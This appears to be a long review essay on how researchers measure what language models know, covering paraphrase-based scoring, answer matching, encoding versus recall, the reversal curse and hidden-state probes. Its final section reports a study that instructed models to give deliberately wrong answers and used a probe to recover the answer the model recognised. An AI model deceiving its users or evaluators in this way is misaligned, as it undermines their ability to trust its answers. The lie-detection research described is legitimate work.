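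On ARC-Easy, the smallest English model scored 71.6% by log-likelihood and its Spanish counterpart scored 66.3% on a translated version, a gap of 5.3 points. Dividing the log-likelihood by the number of characters or tokens widened the gap to 5.9 or 8.0 points, respectively, and the mutual-information correction narrowed it only to 4.4. But when the models generated their own answers, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%. The researchers took this as a sign that the two models had about the same knowledge and that the wording of the options had created the gap.

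The contrast between 5.3 and 0.1 exaggerates the effect of the options' wording, because the prompts differed too. The 5.3 comes from a test that had no worked examples and used the English labels "Question" and "Answer" even for Spanish questions. Spanish labels reduced the gap to 4.0 points. Five worked examples in the model's own language, which the free-answer test had included from the start, reduced it to 1.8, or 2.3 on average over three training runs. These prompt changes removed more than half of the gap without any change to the options' wording. The free answers are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the scoring required an exact match with the listed answer and would have rejected many correct replies in both languages.

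To remove the rest, the researchers propose a method called ParaEval. Claude Opus 4.6 writes about five alternative wordings of every option, right or wrong. Each option then gets the score of its most probable wording:

$$\hat{s}_i = \max_j \log P(a_i^{(j)} \mid q)$$

Here $a_i^{(j)}$ is the $j$th wording of option $i$ and $q$ is the question. The model's choice is the option with the highest $\hat{s}_i$.

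Scoring paraphrases of the options can change an answer in either direction. In a question about ecological relationships, the English model gave the wrong option, "mutualism", a log probability of −3.6 and the right one, "parasite-host", −4.2. The paraphrase "parasitism" got −0.5, which made the answer right. In another question, the model correctly scored "They slow down" higher than "They speed up", but it gave "Their speed increases" −8.1 and "Their speed decreases" −8.2, which made the answer wrong. The original correct answer seems to have depended on the wording. On ARC-Easy, 102 of the small English model's answers changed from wrong to right and 149 from right to wrong.

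The table shows the first-named version's lead in points. The first five rows compare the specially trained models, and the last three compare the English and Spanish scores of existing large models.

| Comparison | Original wording | ParaEval |
|---|---|---|
| English and Spanish, 1 billion parameters, ARC-Easy | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| English and Spanish, 3 billion, MMLU | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| English and Spanish, 8 billion, HellaSwag | 1.6 | 0.5 |
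| Original and reworded English, 1 billion, ARC-Easy | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| Original and reworded English, 1 billion, HellaSwag | 4.4 | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, MMLU | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, ARC-Challenge | 12.2 | 9.9 |

For the large models, most of the gap remains. They did not train on matched texts, so they may really know less in Spanish, and these results can't show how large the gap should be. Even for the matched models, the result depends on using raw log-likelihood. If the scores are divided by the number of characters, ParaEval leaves a gap of 2.5 points on ARC-Easy.

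### The effect of giving one option more chances

The researchers also tried rewording only the right answers. Accuracy rose by about 8 points on ARC-Easy for the smallest English model and by about 14 on ARC-Challenge for the two larger ones. They conclude that unsuitable wording caused a substantial share of the original errors and that the models already had the knowledge.

The results on MMLU cast doubt on this. Rewording only the right answers raised the smallest English model's score from 33% to 62%, but rewording all the options raised it only to 34%. If six wordings of the right answer are scored against one wording of each of three wrong answers, and all nine scores are random draws from the same distribution, a wording of the right answer scores highest 6/9 = 67% of the time. So a model with no knowledge could show a similar rise. This is the problem of repeated tries again, and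 a good reason to reword every option, as ParaEval does. The researchers note that rewording only the right answer gives an optimistic result.

### Should the best wording count?

The researchers take the maximum because they want to find out whether the model knows a fact in any form. They argue that an average or a sum would measure how well the model handles every form. That is true of the average, which one awkward paraphrase can lower a great deal, but not of the sum, since a single probable wording is enough to make it large. The sum is also closer to the probability of the content, which the test is meant to measure.

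The maximum and the sum can choose different answers. If Canberra's invented probability of 0.30 splits evenly between two wordings, each gets 0.15, so the maximum favours Sydney, at 0.20, but the sum still favours Canberra. In practice, the two rules gave similar results. On ARC-Easy, the smallest English model scored 70.5% with the maximum and 71.2% with the sum. The gap to Spanish was 0.3 points with the maximum, 0.6 with the sum and 4.8 with the average.

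An argument for using the maximum is that near-duplicates, such as the same phrase with and without "the", can inflate a sum but not a maximum. That it leaves the smallest gap is a weaker reason, because choosing it on that basis would assume that the true gap is zero, which the experiment was supposed to test.

Whichever rule is used, a paraphrase can change what the question tests. One right answer about identifying minerals was "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile". The paraphrase "Streak test" raised its log probability from −28.9 to −10.6, enough to make it the top-scoring option. But a model could associate minerals with streak tests without having stored how the test is done. The paraphrasing model also answered each question, and the researchers added its answer to the paraphrases only if it was correct, so only the right option could benefit from this step. Even so, right answers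 gained no general advantage. On ARC-Easy in English, the best paraphrase raised the log probability of wrong options by 1.79 on average and that of right ones by 1.50.

### Does translation keep knowledge constant?

The experiment assumes that models trained on the same content know the same things, but the translation probably dropped some facts. Three language models rated 500 translated documents at 4.5 out of 5 for preserving the meaning and 4.4 for completeness, and flagged some texts as slightly cut short.

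A perfect translation would give two models the same opportunity to learn, but they might still learn different amounts. A machine translation may state a fact in more uniform language than the original, which could affect how well a model stores it. On TriviaQA, where models write their own answers to trivia questions, the English models stayed 2.2 to 6.6 points ahead after the researchers improved the prompts and accepted more wordings. The researchers attribute this to correct Spanish answers still missing from the list of accepted answers, and the gaps fell below 2 points when language models graded the replies. But the remaining gap could still reflect a real difference, and 2 points is about the size of the ARC-Easy gap that ParaEval removed.

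The comparison within English avoids differences between languages, but its reworded text had been translated twice. The result also depends on which model writes the paraphrases. On HellaSwag, the model trained on reworded text scored 1.2 points above the other model with Claude's paraphrases and 0.6 points below it with Gemini's. The experiment shows convincingly that wording affects scores, since rewording the options changed hundreds of answers, but it is less convincing as proof that the models' knowledge was identical.

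### Matching written answers

Chandak and colleagues recommend answer matching, in which the tested model receives the question without the options and writes a reply. A second model then receives the question, the reply and the correct answer, and judges whether the reply and the correct answer mean the same thing. This is easier than judging the reply without a reference, because the second model doesn't have to supply the fact.

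The researchers compared scoring methods on difficult maths problems because software can reliably check written solutions. They measured each method's agreement with the software check using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Scoring method | Agreement (π) |
|---|---|
| Rank the options by probability without showing them | 0.07 |
| Show all the options and let the model choose | 0.26 |
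| Ask about each option separately whether it is correct | 0.43 |
| Let DeepSeek-V3 judge the written answer without a reference | 0.72 |
| Let Qwen3-1.7B match the written answer to the reference | 0.97 |

We can infer little about factual tests like BEAR from sentence ranking's poor result of 0.07, because a maths problem usually takes several written steps, which ranking doesn't allow, while naming the capital of Uganda takes none. The standard of comparison also favours written answers. In 85% of the disagreements for ordinary multiple choice, the model chose the right option but could not produce the solution. These count as errors only if the test is supposed to measure whether the model can produce solutions.

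Asking about each option separately gave an estimated accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but the two methods often disagreed about individual questions. Agreement on individual questions matters more than the total when deciding whether a model knows a particular fact. The choice of method also matters when the model sees the options. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, found that common ways of scoring multiple-choice questions, such as comparing letter probabilities and matching the text of the reply, can give inconsistent results.

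Chandak and colleagues also had people grade 800 replies to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Recent models judged whether a reply matched the reference answer about as reliably as a second person did. Without the answer options, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20% across models, and the models' rankings changed on both tests.

With the options hidden, more than half of the questions were too vague or had several right answers, so the researchers had to leave them out. The remaining questions came disproportionately from science and mathematics. Facts from Wikidata are easier to turn into open questions, but a test would still need a complete list of correct answers for cases like South Africa's three capitals. The researchers also did not test whether the matcher would wrongly accept a vague reply or one that named several answers.

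## Is a wrong answer a missing fact or a failure of recall?

A model may name the wrong band when asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. It may never have stored the answer, Oasis, or it may have stored it and failed to produce it. Calderon and colleagues built a test called WikiProfile to tell these cases apart. They call storing a fact "encoding" and producing it in answer to a question "recall".

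WikiProfile has 2,150 facts, taken from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, with ten tests for each.

| Test | Number per fact | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the original text | 1 | A passage about Oasis that stops just before the name of the club |
| Answer a question after the same passage | 1 | The passage, then a question about where the first gig was |
| Direct question | 2 | "Where did Oasis play their first show?" |
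| Reverse question | 2 | "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" |
| Multiple choice | 4 | Each of the four questions above, with four options |

A direct question asks for the name that comes later in the Wikipedia text, and a reverse question asks for the earlier one. Each question has two versions, one with wording close to Wikipedia's and one worded more like a user's question.

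The researchers tested 13 models, collected eight responses to every test, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade them. A model passed a test if more than half of its gradable responses were right. The researchers counted a fact as encoded if the model passed at least one of the two tests that include the passage, and as known only if it passed all four direct and reverse questions. They ran every test with and without reasoning before the answer, but judged encoding only from the runs without reasoning, so that a model couldn't work out the missing name step by step.

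### Five profiles

These results sort each fact into one of five profiles.

| Profile | What the model does with the Oasis fact | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Names the club after the passage and passes all four questions without reasoning | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| Recall with thinking | Names the club after the passage but needs reasoning to pass all four questions | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
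| Recall failure | Names the club after the passage but fails at least one question even with reasoning | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
| Encoding failure | Can't name the club after the passage and fails at least one question even with reasoning | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% | 85.2% |
| Inference without encoding | Can't name the club after the passage but passes all four questions with reasoning | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

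In the last case, the model might reason that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played.

Gemini 3 Pro, one of the leading models of the time, had encoded 98% of the facts, and GPT-5, another, had encoded 95%. Without reasoning, they failed to recall 26% and 34% of all the facts, respectively, even though they had encoded them (the paper's introduction gives the range as 25–33%). With reasoning, these shares fell to 11% and 12%. By this measure, most of their errors were failures of recall. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.2 and the Gemini 3 family, so the results don't cover GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4.

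In Google's Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23% as the models grew, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that scale improves storage more than recall. But recall failures can only occur on facts a model has encoded, and larger models have encoded more. Among the facts each model had encoded, direct recall rose from 6% in the smallest Gemma to 47% in the largest.

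### How much of the gap comes from the definitions?

A model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes at least one of two tests, and as knowing it if it passes all four of another set. As an invented example, suppose a model has an 80% chance of passing each test, with or without the passage, and the results are independent. It would count as having encoded 1 − 0.2² = 96% of the facts and as knowing 0.8⁴ = 41% of them. The gap is 55 points, even though the passage makes no difference. *When a Model Gets a Fact Wrong* (2026), an unsigned blog post about the study, makes the same objection and calls some gap logically inevitable.

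GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded and both reverse questions for 74%, but all four for only about 65%. If knowing a fact required passing only the direct questions, the share of encoded facts that GPT-5 failed to recall would fall from about 35% to 17%, so roughly half of its recall failures depend on requiring both directions. The other half are harder to dismiss, because the answer to the direct questions is the same name that the model could supply after the passage.

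Requiring two wordings may also widen the gap. Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between the wordings in 104 statistical comparisons, but they compared overall success rates. These can match even if a model gets different facts right with each wording, as GPT-4.1 did when Faghih and colleagues paraphrased its questions.

The researchers also varied the 50% pass threshold. Even when they required almost every gradable response to be right, the leading models had still encoded nearly all the facts, and recall failures remained common. The 50% threshold therefore didn't create the gap. Varying the threshold doesn't address the difference between passing one test and passing four, which stayed the same throughout.

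### Could the passage give the answer away?

The passages, which have a median length of about 100 words, could help a model guess the answer. One says that the band Love and Money formed in Glasgow in 1985, names three of its members, and stops before the name of the bassist, Bobby Paterson. That name would be difficult to guess from the passage. Other answers could be easier, so the researchers instructed Gemini 2.5 Pro to reject any that the preceding text made obvious. For example, "South Africa" is a poor choice after a sentence that places an airline in Johannesburg.

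They did not measure how often a model could correctly guess a fact it had not stored. One could estimate this with facts about events after the model's training, which it can't have stored. For the leading models, though, the rate of correct guesses would have to be very high to matter. If GPT-5 could guess half of the facts it had not stored, the usual correction would lower its encoding rate only from 95% to (0.953 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 91%. Guessing could matter more for the smallest Gemma, which passed the encoding test for 14% of the facts. If most of those were guesses, most of its supposed recall failures were really missing facts.

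The opposite error, in which a model has stored a fact but fails both tests with the passage, seems rare. If it were common, many facts would appear not to be encoded even though the model knew them without reasoning. Such facts made up less than 0.5% of the total for every model.

The high encoding rates apply to facts that Wikipedia states prominently, and most language models have probably trained on Wikipedia. Joo, Kim and colleagues (*MAPLE*, 2026) checked for such exposure directly in OLMo 2, a model with public training data. They started with 3,254 candidate facts from Wikipedia and kept the 1,303 for which they found a supporting sentence word for word in the training text. A match shows that the model had a chance to learn the fact but, as they point out, doesn't show that it did.

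### Rare facts

Language models have long done worse on obscure facts, and researchers usually took this to mean the models had not stored them. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages they used with facts from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro's results are typical of the leading models.

| | Least visited pages | Most visited pages | Gap in points |
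|---|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% | 5.0 |
| Encoded facts recalled without reasoning | 63.3% | 84.6% | 21.3 |

Of the rare facts, 5.5% were missing and another 35% were stored but not directly recalled. A wrong answer about an obscure subject is therefore weak evidence that a leading model has not stored the fact, at least if the fact is in Wikipedia.

The researchers also emphasise that the gap between rare and popular facts is much wider for recall than for encoding. The blog post presents this as the best evidence that the definitions did not create the difference between encoding and recall, since an artefact should have affected rare and popular facts alike. But the encoding test is easy, and when nearly every fact passes, the gap in percentage points can't be large. Encoding failures were 11 times as common for rare facts as for popular ones, while recall failures were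 only 2.4 times as common. Rare facts may well be harder to recall, but these figures don't show that rarity affects recall more than encoding.

### The reversal curse

The reverse questions in WikiProfile follow up on a finding by Berglund, Tong and colleagues in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They trained GPT-3 further on statements about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each of the 30 facts in a set appeared in 30 wordings, always with the name and description in the same order. They then asked the model about the facts in both directions.

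| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the model was trained on text that gave the name before the description and was then prompted with the description, the correct name was no more probable than a random name from the training set. Models can reverse a statement when it is in the prompt, so the failure was not due to an inability to reverse statements.

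The researchers also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name her son. The researchers call this evidence tentative because they didn't know whether GPT-4's training text stated each relationship in one order or both.

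How a model is trained seems to affect how well it does on reversal tasks. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one such task for GLM, which had learned to fill gaps in text, and 0% for Llama, which had learned to predict the next token. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on text in both normal and reversed order, keeping names intact, and found that they did much better on reversal tasks.

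In WikiProfile, 12 of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. In multiple choice, nine models did better on the reverse questions, and the other four did about equally well in both directions. Calderon and colleagues argue that a model that hadn't learned the reverse association should have struggled in both formats. They conclude that the models had learned the association in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall.

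The multiple-choice results don't establish that last point. If "Oasis" is one of the options, the model can check where Oasis first played, which is the direct question, and choose correctly without any link from the Boardwalk to Oasis. Berglund and colleagues' comparison of probabilities tests that link better, because the prompt contains only the description, and their model showed no sign of the link. Real facts may be different, since Wikipedia and other sources often state them in both orders. But I think the safest reading of WikiProfile is that a model can store a fact in a form that answers one question and not its reverse. The fact may therefore be stored even if the model gets the reverse question wrong, and a right answer to the direct question doesn't show that the model can use the fact both ways.

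### Does reasoning retrieve facts or infer them?

In models trained to reason before answering, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly. It helped most where recall was weakest. For GPT-5, it reduced the gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2. It is surprising that reasoning helps, because naming the club where a band first played doesn't seem to require any steps.

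Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations. Reasoning might make the answers more varied, so one is more likely to be right by chance. It might let the model infer the fact from other facts, or help it retrieve the fact itself.

More variety would produce at least one right answer to more questions, but it wouldn't make the model right nearly every time. In most of the models trained to reason, consistent success also became more common, so variety can't be the main explanation. The Gemma 3 models, which reasoned only because they were prompted to, were right at least once on more questions but consistently right on fewer, so variety may explain much of their gain.

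To separate retrieval from inference, the researchers compared facts the model had encoded with facts it had not. Reasoning recovered only 5–20% of the non-encoded facts, which suggests that it mostly retrieves facts the model has already encoded. The comparison has three weaknesses. Gemini 3 Pro had only about 40 facts in the non-encoded group. Many of the encoded facts were missed only on the reverse questions, so reasoning had less to correct. The researchers also acknowledge that a model that has not stored a fact may lack the related facts it would need to infer it.

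Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested the mechanism more directly by replacing the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on a corrected version of SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on simple template questions. Writing the sentence only once helped less. The extra tokens give the model more computation before it answers, which helps even when the text contains nothing to reason from.

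The content of the reasoning also helped. The researchers extracted the facts that the model had mentioned, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning turned off. These facts helped more than meaningless text of similar length. For example, the model could name the tenth king of Nepal after seeing a list of the first nine. It seems to have retrieved the name from a memorised sequence, but in other cases related facts could make the answer easier to guess by narrowing down the candidates.

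Gekhman and colleagues also noticed that models often list possible answers while reasoning, which suggests one way to overcome the reversal curse. A model could list bands from Manchester and check where each one first played, using only the direct link. It would be retrieving a stored fact, but through a search that we might also call inference.

Reasoning can also lead a model to a wrong answer. On the corrected SimpleQA, 41.4% of answers were right when every fact in the reasoning was true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. Some of this gap probably arises because hard questions cause both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question. Joo and colleagues found a similar trade-off with prompts that make a model write down what it knows before answering. These prompts recovered more missed answers than the other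 methods the researchers tried, including some answers that had never appeared in 20 random attempts, but they also turned some right answers into wrong ones.

### Giving the model the first token

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) looked for recall failures without using the original passage. It gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. For answers of at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on three sets of English questions. A random first token lowered accuracy.

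But the first token is also a clue. Someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" might guess Paris without knowing the answer. To control for this, the researchers gave four of the models a correct and an incorrect first token on separate attempts at the same question. They chose questions for which the correct token had not been among the model's likely choices, and matched the two tokens by probability and type of answer. The models continued more confidently from the correct token in 60–67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. If confidence is a fair sign of recognition, this suggests, after correcting for guessing, that the models recognised the right beginning in about a fifth to a third of cases. This is good evidence that some of the errors were recall failures, but many of the corrected answers may still have been guesses that the clue made easier.

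Training can also change recall without a matching change in recognition. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that after a model was trained on questions from one specialised field, its score on TriviaQA fell from 65% to 44%, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests stayed stable or rose slightly. The tests cover different facts, so the model could still have lost the trivia facts themselves. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) describes training that improves recall, in which a model trains on its own rare correct answers and then gives them more reliably. This works only if the model already produces the correct answer occasionally, and some of those answers may be lucky guesses that training makes more frequent.

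## Do models hold facts that their outputs never show?

Reasoning or a different prompt can bring out facts that a direct question misses, but a model may also store facts that never reach its output. Researchers look for these with internal probes, which are small classifiers trained to read one property from the model's hidden states. A hidden state is the list of numbers that a layer produces for each token as the model processes text. In models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, this list has about 4,000 entries.

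Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, used the simplest kind, a linear probe, to predict whether a model was about to recall a fact. They gave models unfinished statements about films, songs, cities and football players, and took the hidden state $x$ of the last token before the answer. The probe turns this into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

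Here $w$ holds one weight for each number in $x$, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is high for known facts and low for the others, while the language model's parameters stay fixed. With a two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, the probe was right for 82% of new examples, compared with 51% for a random baseline. The labels made the task easier because they contrasted answers with most of their tokens among the model's top 500 predictions with answers that had most of their tokens in the bottom 30% of its vocabulary.

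A probe that predicts whether a model will answer correctly could succeed by learning which questions are hard, without any information about the answers. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by predicting one model's successes from another model's hidden states. The other model's states usually worked about as well, because the two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. A model's own states had a consistent advantage, of about 5%, only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A probe that compares several answers to the same question avoids this problem, because the difficulty of the question is the same for every answer.

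### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, build their definition of knowledge on such comparisons. For a question $q$, let $C$ be the set of correct answers, including different wordings, and $D$ a set of plausible wrong ones. A scoring method $S$ gives each answer a number. The model's knowledge of the fact is the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

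$$K_q = \frac{1}{|C|\,|D|} \sum_{c \in C} \sum_{d \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[S(q,c) > S(q,d)\big]$$

The term in bold is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise, so a tie counts as a failure. In an invented example, a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.25, "Sydney" 0.20, "Melbourne" 0.06, "the city of Canberra" 0.05 and "Perth" 0.02. Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the three wrong ones gives six pairs. "Canberra" outranks all three wrong cities, but "the city of Canberra" outranks only Perth, so $K_q$ is 4/6, or 67%. LAMA's first-place rule would count the model as fully correct because "Canberra" ranks first. By this definition, a model has full knowledge of the fact only if the correct answer outranks the wrong one in every pair.

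The result depends on the scoring method. External scores use only the probabilities a model gives to tokens, while internal scores can also use its hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average $K$ than every external score, by a statistically reliable margin.

### The *Inside-Out* experiment

The study used about 1,700 questions built from Wikidata, on four relations: who a person is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician and who wrote a book. Gekhman and colleagues chose these relations because the answers are hard to guess and each question normally has only one. They tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, all instruction-trained models from 2023 and 2024.

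For each question, a model generated its most probable answer and then 1,000 randomly sampled ones. For 64% of questions, the listed answer was not among these, so the researchers added it. They used another language model, Qwen2.5 14B, to judge which answers were correct, because most correct answers were worded differently from the listed one and exact matching would have missed them.

The researchers tried three external scores: the probability of the answer string, that probability normalised for length, and P(True). To compute P(True), they prompted the model with the question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and took the probability the model gave to the label for "correct".

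The internal score was the output of a linear probe, which read the model's hidden state after the model had processed the question and a candidate answer. The researchers trained the probe on 2,000 other questions for which the model's most probable answer matched the listed one, so the model could probably answer nearly all of them. For each question, the matching answer was the positive example, and a wrong answer sampled at a high randomness setting was the negative one. Training on questions that the model got wrong might have taught the probe to detect whether the model knew the answer at all, instead of which answer was right.

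The probe beat the best external score for every model on every relation. The relative gap averaged 40%, but it was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. A 40% relative gap would mean, for example, that the probe ranked 70% of pairs correctly and the best external score ranked 50% correctly. P(True) was always the best external score, so the models could often verify an answer they were unlikely to write.

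The researchers illustrate this with the question of which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. These are Gemma's scores:

| Answer | Correct | String probability | P(True) | Internal probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
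| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe ranks every pair correctly but gives even the best answer a probability below one half, so someone who used it to accept or reject single answers would have rejected all six. Both correct answers also contain the word "Volvo", which is in the question, so a probe that gave higher scores to answers resembling the question would have done well here too.

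### Right answers that never came up

For 56% of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of all questions, the model never produced the right answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong one. That share falls to 7.2% if the answer's string probability must also be below 1%.

An answer with a probability of 0.1% has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 independent samples, and one with a probability of 0.3% has a 5% chance. Most of the missing answers were therefore very improbable, but some could easily appear in another thousand samples.

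The probe ranked the right answer first far more often than random scoring would. When asked whom a person had married, the models gave more than 200 different answers per question, on average. With 200 wrong candidates, a random score would put the right answer first about 0.5% of the time. The probe did so for about 16% of the questions on which every sampled answer was wrong (9% out of 56%).

The probe was less useful for picking answers. A probe can order many more pairs correctly and still seldom rank a correct answer first. The models' most probable answers were right 21.2% of the time, and choosing the probe's top-ranked answer from the 1,000 samples raised this to only 23.7%. The probe's choices would have been right 32.0% of the time if the listed answer had always been among the candidates. Gemma had the largest gap between internal and external scores but gained the least from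 the probe, rising from 22.7% to 23.7%.

### Did the probe learn the task?

A trained probe can learn the task from its training examples instead of revealing what the model has stored, a danger that *Not One Belief* (2026) notes for probes in general. Gekhman and colleagues used different facts in the training and test questions, so the probe couldn't memorise the answers. Training on half as many questions also gave nearly the same results. But the probe still had an advantage over the external scores because only the probe was trained on labelled answers.

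The choice of training examples may have mattered more. Every positive example matched the listed answer exactly, whereas the negative ones came from unusually random sampling. The probe could have learned to favour names written the way Wikidata writes them. When the researchers then added a listed answer that the model had never produced, the probe might have ranked it first partly because of how it was written.

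One could check this by swapping listed answers between similar questions. If the probe often ranked the writer of one obscure French novel first for another, it would be responding to something other than the fact. A network with random parameters, which Zhong and colleagues used to test prompts, would also be a useful comparison, since it has no facts for a probe to find.

The form of an answer can help predict whether it is correct. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had models write conclusions to logical arguments and tried to predict which were correct. For a four-billion-parameter model whose answers two other language models had graded, ten simple features of the text, such as its length and format, worked better than a probe. Wrong conclusions were often fragments, which made them easier to detect from their form. Short names offer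 fewer such clues, but the comparison takes little effort and would be worth making for facts as well.

### Truth or likelihood?

True statements are usually more probable than false ones, so a probe might track likelihood instead of truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its truth probes may track likelihood or coherence. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) introduces a test set in which truth and likelihood are opposed, to test which one a probe tracks.

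The positive examples in the *Inside-Out* training set were the answers to which the model gave the highest probability, so correctness was correlated with probability in the training data. But the probe can't have been simply reproducing string probability, since it ranked first some answers that the model almost never gave. It may still have combined how likely an answer generally sounds with other clues.

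Research on grammar has a good control for this. Grammatical sentences also tend to be more probable than ungrammatical ones. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, looked for grammaticality in the hidden states of 25 models. Their probe, which is even simpler than a trained classifier, subtracts the average hidden state for ungrammatical sentences from the average for grammatical ones, then measures how far a new sentence's hidden state lies along the resulting direction.

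To break the link between grammaticality and probability, the researchers built the probe from the least probable fifth of grammatical sentences and the most probable fifth of ungrammatical ones. A probe that relied on probability would have learned the wrong rule from these sentences and failed on others. But average accuracy fell by at most 3.19 percentage points for any model, and it rose for some. Accuracy in English was only about 67% for the five strongest models, compared with 50% by chance, so a three-point drop is noticeable but not a large loss. A separate study, *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), found that grammaticality probes' scores correlated only moderately with string probability.

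Li and Kim also trained probes on shuffled labels to measure how accurate a probe could be without any real signal. They counted a probe as successful only if it beat this baseline reliably and by at least five points.

For facts, the equivalent would be to train a probe on improbable true answers and probable false ones. This is harder than for grammar, because researchers also need some assurance that the model has stored the true answers. Unusual wordings could help. If a model readily answers "Canberra" when asked for Australia's capital, "the city of Canberra" is a true answer with a low probability, and "Sydney" may well be a false one with a higher probability. Researchers could train a probe on many such pairs and then test it on answers in their ordinary wording.

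### Would a better output score close the gap?

*Inside-Out* defines knowledge as hidden only if the internal score beats every possible external score, but it tested only three external scores. Villuri and colleagues show how much the choice of external score can matter. They asked a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time, so it scored 50%.

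A model's yes-or-no answers can be inaccurate even when its output scores distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones. One model leaned towards "yes" throughout, though more strongly when the conclusion was valid, and its answers were 50% accurate. The gap between its output scores for "yes" and "no" ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one in 89% of random pairs, compared with 96% for a probe on its hidden states. Requiring a larger gap before counting an answer as "yes" raised accuracy to 81% without using the hidden states. With an eight-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage in ranking over the output scores shrank to less than one percentage point.

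These were logic problems, and a general lean towards "yes" can't explain the results of *Inside-Out*, because the ranking stays the same if P(True) is too high by the same amount for every answer. The lesson about strong comparisons still applies, because P(True) might do better with worked examples or an average over several prompts, and string probability might do better if the probabilities of all wordings of an answer were added together. Such improvements could perhaps remove Llama's 14% gap, but they would be much less likely to remove Gemma's 57% gap.

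The result may also depend on how the questions were worded. The full definition averages $K$ over all paraphrases of a question, but the researchers used only one to reduce computation. The 1,700 questions therefore share four templates, one for each relation, including the awkward "Which company is [X] produced by?" If a template suited the probe better than it suited P(True), adding more questions with the same template would not have averaged this out.

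### A test for concealed recognition

Another kind of probe looks for facts that a model has reason to withhold. It borrows from the Concealed Information Test, in which an investigator shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and looks for a stronger bodily response to the true one. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) applies this idea to multiple-choice questions. The method starts with questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. For each question, it subtracts the average hidden state of the wrong options from the hidden state of the right one, then averages these differences into a single direction. On a new question, it takes the option furthest along this direction as the one the model recognises.

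Dingeto told eight models from five families to give wrong answers to questions they could answer. The method still identified the right option. Its balanced accuracy, which gives each answer position equal weight, was 0.70 to 0.87. On questions the models couldn't answer, it was 0.28 to 0.40, close to the 0.25 expected by chance.

When a model lies about a question with only two options, a probe can find the true answer by detecting which one the model is about to give and choosing the other. A probe of this kind scored 0.985, but it fell to chance when Dingeto controlled for this by training it on honest answers and testing it on lies. The direction described above passed the same test.

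Another experiment tested whether the direction affects the model's answers. Adding it to the hidden states of a wrong option made Gemma-2-9B choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. The model therefore seems to use this information, though the intervention usually failed.
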